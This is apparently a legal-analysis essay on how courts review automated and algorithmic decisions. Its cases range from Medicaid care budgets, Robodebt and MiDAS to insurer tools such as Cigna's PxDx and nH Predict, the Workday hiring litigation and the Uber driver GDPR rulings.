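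Salem considers the objection that officials' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. The EPA might take costs into account when it sets air quality standards, consciously or not, although the Clean Air Act forbids it. Courts cannot read officials' minds, so they review the procedure instead. Salem would not extend the same tolerance to AI, because human imperfection is unavoidable, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing.

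The argument from choice is weak if the model makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. A model is also easier to examine than an official in one respect, because an agency can run the same file through it a hundred times with one fact changed.

The argument from accountability is better. An official who signs a reason takes responsibility for it, whether or not it describes her actual thinking. Lawyers can sometimes question her about it. She has to treat the next similar case the same way or explain the difference, and she loses in court if the facts she stated are false. An official can take responsibility for AI-drafted reasons too, if she checks them against the file and agrees with them. She should then be able to answer a question the letter does not cover, such as what she would have decided if the daughter had helped only at weekends.

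## Benefits and health coverage

In the best-known disputes over automated benefits decisions, claimants won because the agency had not announced its formula, had not explained a cut or had no legal basis for a debt, so courts rarely had to review the official's reasons. Disputes over private health insurance are newer and mostly undecided. In those cases, the wording of the insurance plan can determine how closely a judge examines a refusal of coverage.

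### Four public systems

#### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for help that lets disabled adults in Idaho live at home. The state caps each person's annual budget, using software to calculate the cap from an outside assessor's answers, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. In July 2011 the state changed the software's variables and weights, and many budgets fell. It sent people notices that gave the new figure without explaining it. The complaint in the case, published by Courthouse News, alleged cuts of up to 42%.

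Participants brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and won an order restoring their earlier services, which the Ninth Circuit left in place in 2015. The next year Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the participants. The judge also criticised the thin and unreliable records the state had used to build the software. A due process claim can therefore challenge a budget's accuracy, because a clear notice does not make an arbitrary budget fair.

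The state agreed in 2016 to build a new system, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, it has still not put a fair one in place. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In 2023 the state was considering a tool whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The state had to release the manual or choose another tool.

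#### Arkansas's care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help disabled Medicaid recipients received at home. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgment with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by their assessment answers and gives each group a number of hours. Seven recipients sued a year later, alleging that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

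In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given adequate public notice before applying the formula to about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. He banned its use until the state adopted it properly. A week later he held the department in contempt for disobeying him, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

Evidence in the litigation showed that the software had miscalculated hours for people with cerebral palsy, but the court based its ruling on the missing notice. The state also could not return to letting nurses set the hours. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told the state it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", Arkansas Online reported. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, CMS had approved the programme on the understanding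 that the state would use an objective tool. A court that strikes down a formula may therefore leave officials with no approved way to decide.

#### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS looked for unemployment claimants whose information did not match their employers' records. It sent them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant did not reply in time, the system could find fraud without any official examining the case. The state then demanded that claimants repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

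Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Michigan settled for $20 million. Taking someone's wages without notice is unlawful even if the person committed fraud, so the case did not depend on the error rate.

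#### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. Welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the average as the amount earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, his income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If he could not disprove this with old payslips, the government demanded repayment.

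In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that it had no proper basis for one such debt, and the Federal Court of Australia made a declaration to that effect. The law required officials to know what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, which they could not determine from an annual average. In 2021 the court approved a settlement for a much larger group. By then it was clear that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

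| System | Legal ground | Result for claimants | Did a court rule on accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho budget software | Due process | Services restored; new system still pending | Partly |
| Arkansas care formula | No proper public notice | Ban until the state adopted the formula lawfully | No |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Due process under the state constitution | $20 million settlement | No, the 93% figure comes from the state's own review |
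| Australia's Robodebt | No legal basis for the debts | Refunds and compensation | No, the government conceded the test case |

A claimant can challenge a decision for missing notice or a lack of legal authority without a software expert, but the victory may be temporary. Under Judge Griffen's order, Arkansas could have brought back the same formula, with the same faults, after giving proper notice.

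### When courts defer to a private health plan

Most Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of these plans. A plan's administrator, often an insurance company, decides whether to pay a claim, and a member who disagrees can sue.

The US Supreme Court set the standard of review in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold its plastics division and refused severance pay to employees who kept their jobs under the buyer. The Court held that judges review a denial of benefits de novo unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide who qualifies or to interpret the plan. If it does, the judge asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion.

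Employers and insurers responded by adding clauses to their plans that give administrators discretion over claims. Some states forbid such clauses in insurance policies, and the Ninth Circuit upheld Montana's ban in 2009. Courts can therefore apply different standards of review to two people with the same illness and the same denial because of one sentence in a plan document.

An insurer that both decides claims and pays them has a conflict of interest. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the insurer had encouraged a woman with a heart condition to tell the government she could not work, which reduced what it owed her. It later decided she could work and stopped her payments. The Supreme Court kept the deferential standard but told judges to weigh the conflict as one factor. The conflict counts for more if circumstances suggest it affected the decision, and for less if the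 insurer took steps to prevent that, such as separating claims staff from the finance department. A judge could apply this to software by asking who set the threshold for refusing claims and whether they did so to save money.

#### Was there any discretion to defer to?

Courts apply the deferential standard on the assumption that the administrator used the discretion the plan gave it. In *Nichols v. Prudential* (2005), an insurer failed to decide a disability appeal in time. The federal appeals court in New York reviewed the claim de novo, because judges defer only to actual exercises of discretion. If software refused a claim and nobody considered it, the member can argue that the court has no exercise of discretion to defer to.

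The insurer could reply that its doctors exercised discretion in advance, when they wrote the rules that the software applies. Public law offers some support for this argument. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a published table to determine whether suitable jobs existed for people of a given age, education, work experience and physical ability. But the agency still had to assess each claimant's own abilities at a hearing. The argument therefore works much better for a rule that a certain test is never necessary for a certain diagnosis than for a forecast that one patient needs 19 days of rehabilitation, because the forecast is a finding about a person.

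An insurer could also cite *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), in which the Court held that an administrator does not lose deference after a single honest mistake. That holding would help an insurer whose software had a bug, but not one that routinely signed refusals without reading them.

No US appeals court is known to have decided whether courts should still defer to an insurer's decision when an algorithm made it. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth may help answer this question, although the UnitedHealth case falls outside ERISA.

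### Cigna and PxDx

PxDx is a Cigna process that compares the treatment on a claim with preset criteria. Members allege that Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which would total about 100 hours. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the members' claims broke the law.

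According to the members, Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, using the PxDx algorithm. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed that the deferential standard applied and still rejected Cigna's reading. He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds per request, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

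The ruling came early in the case, when a judge has to accept the members' allegations as true. It also left them with less than it might seem:

- Three of the six members could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna gave sworn evidence that it had not used the process on their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary.
- The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to try again, because the members had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.
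- A claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan fiduciary went ahead. It could lead to an order changing how Cigna handles claims.
- So did a claim under a California law that lets only a qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary.

A member can have a strong case that nobody reviewed her claim but a weak case for payment, because review is a matter of process, while the right to payment depends on what the plan covers.

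The case has not reached trial. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with those in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the members to apply to represent a wider class and 17 May 2027 for all remaining motions.

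### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Many of them choose a private version called Medicare Advantage. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

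UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing him with about six million others. A lawsuit over the tool alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals of coverage, and that about 90% of the refusals they appealed were reversed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Patients probably appeal the worst refusals more often, so the alleged reversal rate is not the tool's error rate, although critics often present it as one.

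Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also reports that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to individual patients, it allowed less than five hours' difference on a 20-day stay. Such a target would be strong evidence that staff had little freedom to disagree with the software, even if they read every file.

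ERISA does not govern Medicare Advantage, and federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' state-law claims, leaving those for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court has to decide whether it kept that promise, not whether nH Predict is accurate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

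In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records from its internal AI review board and performance measures for the staff who recommend care. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, which the judge considered irrelevant to a contract claim, although someone challenging the tool's accuracy would need them.

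Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August, the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

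### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay.

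In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed private insurers to run hearings on some Medicare claims. It found no bias, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no financial interest in the result. WISeR's contractors have a financial interest in the result, so the precedent protects them less.

CMS says a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss a resubmitted request with another clinician. A contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But patients may rarely appeal, because Medicare's usual rules don't let them appeal the advance refusal itself. The doctor must first treat the patient, submit a bill and have Medicare reject it.

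The programme's early record is poor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sued for its documents. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) found widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) published more than 800 further pages, including letters from CMS to its contractors. Hanson reports that in February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three days. Hanson also reports that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. It blamed technical problems and said they had not affected clinical review.

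Hanson cautions that the letters do not show whether anyone lost needed care. But a court can review the problems they reveal without assessing the AI, since a patient who never receives a letter is given no reasons to respond to.

CMS launched the pilot with *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a notice in the government's official journal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress (decision reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record*, 2026). The GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. Patients will struggle to use these findings in court, because most judges read the statute behind the GAO's conclusion as barring lawsuits, and Congress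 has also limited judicial review of how CMS designs its pilots.

Congress could end the pilot sooner than a court could. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against considering a repeal, but a House committee has approved a ban on funding it, and the current spending law expires on 11 December 2026.

### Federal rules on human review

The main US rules on government AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about access to public services. An agency cannot avoid the label just by having an official approve the output, so the category is wider than "solely automated" decisions in British law.

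Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using the system, unless they granted a waiver. They must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

These instructions bind federal agencies, so they should cover WISeR but not Arkansas's formula or Cigna's plans. A patient probably cannot sue simply because an agency ignored the instructions, but she could cite them as evidence that CMS should have tested a system before using it.

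Since January 2024, binding rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a qualified health professional review any refusal. CMS told them in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that insurers may not refuse care based only on a prediction from other patients' data.

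### From 56 hours to 32

In an invented case, Nora is 68, lives alone and cannot turn over in bed without help. For years a nurse assessed her, and her state's Medicaid program paid for 56 hours of care a week. This year an assessor fills in a questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a score that entitles her to 32 hours. An official signs the cut two minutes after opening her file. The letter to Nora contains her score and her new hours.

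Nora asks for a hearing. Her doctor testifies that she needs 56 hours because she gets pressure sores if nobody turns her. The state's only evidence is the score, and the hearing officer upholds the cut because the software calculated the score correctly. Nora goes to court. Suppose her state's law requires judges to uphold findings backed by substantial evidence, while a neighbouring state's law requires them to decide de novo how many hours a person needs.

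The difference between the two states' standards of review affects only the number of hours. Both judges decide for themselves whether the state adopted the formula lawfully. If the state gave no public notice, Nora therefore wins in both places, as the Arkansas recipients did.

Both judges order the state to produce the questionnaire and find that it has no question about pressure sores. Under substantial evidence review, the judge must decide whether a reasonable person could still accept the score as proof of Nora's needs. *Biestek* does not automatically rule out the score, but the state would need test results or a witness who can defend the tool. Under de novo review, the judge can give the score little weight and rely on the doctor, without ruling on the tool in general.

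Whether a person decided Nora's case matters much more under substantial evidence review than under de novo review, where the judge gives the official's view no weight. Under substantial evidence review, the judge is supposed to defer to the official's finding, but the official spent two minutes on the case, and nobody could have read Nora's medical file in that time. The hearing could have made up for this, but the hearing officer only checked the arithmetic.

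The letter is inadequate under either standard, because Nora could not tell from it what the state believed about her. Judges in both states would weigh the *Mathews* factors, and a person who cannot turn over in bed has a very strong interest in keeping her care. But the de novo judge can hear her evidence and decide how many hours she gets, while the other judge would normally send the case back.

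The state can calculate 32 hours correctly without explaining why 32 hours are enough. A judge reviewing for substantial evidence cannot supply a better reason for the state, so the judge remands the case. A judge reviewing de novo does not need the state's reasons and awards 56 hours based on the doctor's evidence.

Nora has won in both states, but only the de novo judge has given her the hours. Suppose the state then reconsiders the case properly. A nurse spends two hours with Nora and concludes that 32 hours would be sufficient if she had a mattress that turned her automatically. The doctor disagrees. A new hearing officer considers both opinions and explains why he prefers the nurse's. A court applying the substantial evidence standard would now uphold the cut, because a reasonable person could accept the nurse's opinion. A judge reviewing the case de novo may agree with the nurse or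 may prefer the opinion of the doctor, who has treated Nora for nine years.

| Evidence for 32 hours | Substantial evidence | De novo review |
|---|---|---|
| A score from an untested tool | Back to the state | The judge sets the hours, probably at 56 |
| A score from a tool that matched nurses' assessments of similar people | The cut may stand if someone also considered the doctor's evidence | The judge weighs the score against the doctor's evidence |
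| A nurse's own assessment, with clear reasons | The cut stands | The judge chooses between the nurse and the doctor |

Nora's lawyer should also ask whether the nurse saw the figure of 32 before visiting. If she did, automation bias may have influenced her opinion. A judge reviewing de novo can discount the opinion for that reason, but a judge reviewing for substantial evidence will probably accept it unless something in the file casts real doubt on her independence.

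The delay from a remand can also harm Nora. If she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, federal Medicaid rules generally require the state to keep paying for 56 hours until the hearing decision, but that protection may not last through a court case. If the lower figure applies for six months while the court and the state reconsider, she goes without 624 hours of help, even if the state later decides she needed them.

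## Hiring, pay and dismissal

A state that cuts someone's care can expect a judge to examine how it reached the decision, but a private employer that rejects a job applicant usually faces no such review. In most of the United States, a private employer may dismiss a worker for a bad reason or for none. Anyone who sues a private employer has to show that it broke a statute or a contract.

The employer's latitude depends on the type of claim. In a discrimination claim, the court decides for itself whether the employer broke the law, but in a British unfair dismissal claim, it accepts any decision that a reasonable employer could have made.

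### Britain: two tests for one dismissal

Employment tribunals hear most workplace claims in Great Britain. To dismiss someone fairly, an employer needs an acceptable reason, such as misconduct, and must act reasonably in treating that reason as enough to dismiss. In *Iceland Frozen Foods v Jones* (1982), the Employment Appeal Tribunal told tribunals not to substitute their own view of what the employer should have done. One reasonable employer might dismiss a worker where another would give a warning, and both decisions are within the "range of reasonable responses".

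Employers have the same latitude over how far they investigate. In *Sainsbury's v Hitt* (2002), a supermarket dismissed a man after finding missing razor blades in his locker. He said somebody else must have put them there, and the tribunal thought the company should have looked into this further. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal because a reasonable employer could have stopped investigating when Sainsbury's did.

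Suppose a retailer's software flags a cashier's refunds as probable theft. If a manager checks the till records, hears her explanation and still believes she stole, a tribunal will probably accept the dismissal, even if the software is sometimes wrong. A manager who relies on the flag alone has a weaker case, because the employer needs reasonable grounds for its belief. If, for example, 20 of the retailer's 2,000 cashiers steal, and the software flags 90% of the thieves and 5% of everyone else, it flags 18 thieves and 99 honest people.

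The cashier can claim unfair dismissal only if she has worked for her employer for at least two years. This minimum falls to six months on 1 January 2027. Job applicants cannot claim unfair dismissal.

Employers have less latitude in discrimination claims than in unfair dismissal claims. In *City of York Council v Grosset* (2018), a teacher with cystic fibrosis was dismissed for showing an 18-rated horror film to a class of 15- and 16-year-olds. He was under severe stress from a workload that his illness made hard to manage. The tribunal found that the dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses, but that the council had discriminated against him because his mistake arose from his disability and dismissal was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal saw no contradiction, since the tribunal has to assess proportionality for itself in a discrimination claim.

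An employer that follows an AI score can lose in the same way. A call centre might reasonably dismiss the staff its software ranks slowest, but still have to justify applying that ranking to a man with a stammer.

### What American discrimination law requires

American courts also decide discrimination claims afresh, but an employer's trust in a score matters only in some claims. If a worker alleges intentional discrimination, courts ask why the employer acted. Many judges accept a reason the employer honestly believed, even if mistaken, so a manager who sincerely trusted a biased score has a fairly good defence.

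Disparate impact claims don't depend on the employer's motive. The worker must show that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. In age cases, the employer has to show only that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to enforce disparate impact rules as little as possible, which leaves most enforcement to private lawsuits.

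| Claim | What the court decides | Does it help the employer to have followed an AI score? |
|---|---|---|
| British unfair dismissal | Could a reasonable employer have dismissed this worker after this investigation? | Yes, if someone checked the score and heard the worker |
| British discrimination arising from disability | Was the treatment proportionate? | Only if relying on the score was itself proportionate |
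| US intentional discrimination | Did the employer act because of race, sex, age or another protected trait? | Often, if it did not know the score was biased |
| US disparate impact | Did the practice exclude a group disproportionately without adequate justification? | No, the employer has to justify the tool |

### Houston's teachers

In the United States, public employees with secure contracts are also protected from losing their jobs without due process. Teachers used this protection to challenge a secret algorithm in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

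From 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with SAS's EVAAS software. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and managers' appraisals depended partly on meeting that goal.

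SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district never audited the scores. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert could not do so either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district would not promptly correct a mistake if someone found one, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

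Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the claim that this procedure was unfair, Courthouse News reported. Texas gave teachers a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses, but a hearing is of little use to a teacher who cannot check the score used against her. He had to decide only whether teachers could find out if the software had calculated their scores correctly, not whether test results are a good measure of teaching.

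The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, but the court rejected this claim under the lenient rational basis test. Two federal judges in Tennessee had already allowed value-added scores under the same test, in cases listed in Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district settled in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

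A teacher at a private school could not have brought the due process claim. She would have needed a promise in her contract or evidence of discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

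#### The vendor as agent

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it only sells software and that the anti-discrimination statutes cover employers. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person who reads CVs, and thought that doing so would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

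She did not extend this to every supplier. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes the older ones, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to reject.

Lin also tested Workday's argument against a hypothetical supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If agents could not be liable, it seemed nobody would be.

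Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself discriminated on purpose, since Mobley had alleged only that the company knew about the effects. The disparate impact claims survived.

#### Who is in the group

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. They must be 40 or over and have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, not recommended them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One Workday tool rates how well an applicant's skills match the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and the parties had to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

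Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She later added applicants assessed by a separate product, HiredScore, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

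More than 15,000 people have joined, a tiny share of those the definition could cover.

#### The current stage

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue one by one, and to refuse the nationwide classes that Mobley's lawyers want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the disputed features as from 112 that had.

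The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or are rejected, so their accounts would look similar whether or not the software was biased. It would be better to compare how older and younger applicants for the same jobs fared with the features on and off. Workday says that the data the applicants' lawyers obtained contains no ages and that their expert did not analyse age. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years instead.

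The applicants also cannot obtain the results of Workday's own bias tests. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court held in June 2026 that lawyer-client privilege protects them. A company can therefore involve its lawyers in testing a tool and keep a bad result private, although it would normally lose the privilege if it relied on the tests in its defence.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday may later have better prospects on appeal, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Lin disagrees with those courts, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday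 AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but it has since deleted guidance it had cited.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

European workers can also use data protection law, which does not require them to prove discrimination. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the dismissal case. Without any personal contact, Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, which cut off their income.

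Uber replied that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers). Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court therefore held that the closures were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

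The court reached that conclusion without needing an override rate. It required Uber to show that the review was real, which is sensible because only the company knows who its reviewers are and what they looked at. Later that year, the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores made such claims even easier.

The drivers did not win their jobs back. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber had to explain the decisions and that the court rejected its argument about trade secrets. When Uber still had not properly explained two of the dismissals, a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU. The court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, but a driver who knows the basis of the accusation can contest it.

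The other two cases were partly about pay. Drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set prices, and how Ola used "earning profiles" and fraud scores. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary by Metikoš (2023), the court granted most of the requests. In a newer collective claim, WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides automatically.

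That claim will be harder to resolve than one about dismissals, because a company can hardly have a person consider the price of every ride, as it can with each dismissal. Uber could argue that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers. Article 22 allows automated decisions on that ground if drivers can obtain human intervention and contest the result. A court would then have to decide what the right to contest requires when the decision is the price of a nine-euro ride.

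### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. It requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Companies must have enough reviewers with the training and authority to overrule the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

Workers also gain rights after the decision:

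- an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a person to discuss it with;
- written reasons, no later than the day it takes effect, if the company suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay;
- a review on request, with a reasoned written answer within two weeks;
- a correction if the decision infringed their rights, or compensation if a correction is impossible.

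Because these rights cover decisions that software merely "supported", a driver no longer has to show that the human review was symbolic before she can ask for an explanation. The directive does not specify how closely a court should examine the outcome, so French and Polish judges could give the same reasoned refusal different weight.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is not yet clear how many did so in time. A driver in a country that missed the deadline cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. She can still ask the court to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she keeps her rights under the GDPR.

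### American state and city rules

American states have added their own rules, but these keep changing. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and instead requires notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct the data and ask for human review.

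California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring and management tools. They require employers to keep data from these tools for four years and allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias. This could put pressure on a company that claims privilege over its bias tests, because it would then be unable to cite them.

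California's privacy regulations apply to employers from 1 January 2027, but only to tools that replace or substantially replace human judgment. To stay outside them, an employer needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Uber's reviewers would probably have failed that test because there was not enough evidence of what they knew.

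Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but state auditors criticised its enforcement in December 2025.

### Gardner-Denver and the case for a split

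In *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), the US Supreme Court had to reconcile narrow review of one decision with fresh review of another. The company had dismissed Harrell Alexander, a Black drill operator, for making too many defective parts. His union took the case to arbitration, where he said race was the real reason. The arbitrator found just cause for the dismissal and did not mention race.

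The lower courts held that Alexander could not take his discrimination claim to court after taking it to arbitration. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The arbitrator's job was to apply the union's contract, and courts rarely disturb labour awards on contract questions, but Congress had given discrimination claims to the courts. A judge therefore had to decide the claim de novo. The judge could still treat the award as evidence, and give it more weight if the arbitrator had fully considered discrimination, followed a fair procedure, compiled an adequate record and had relevant expertise.

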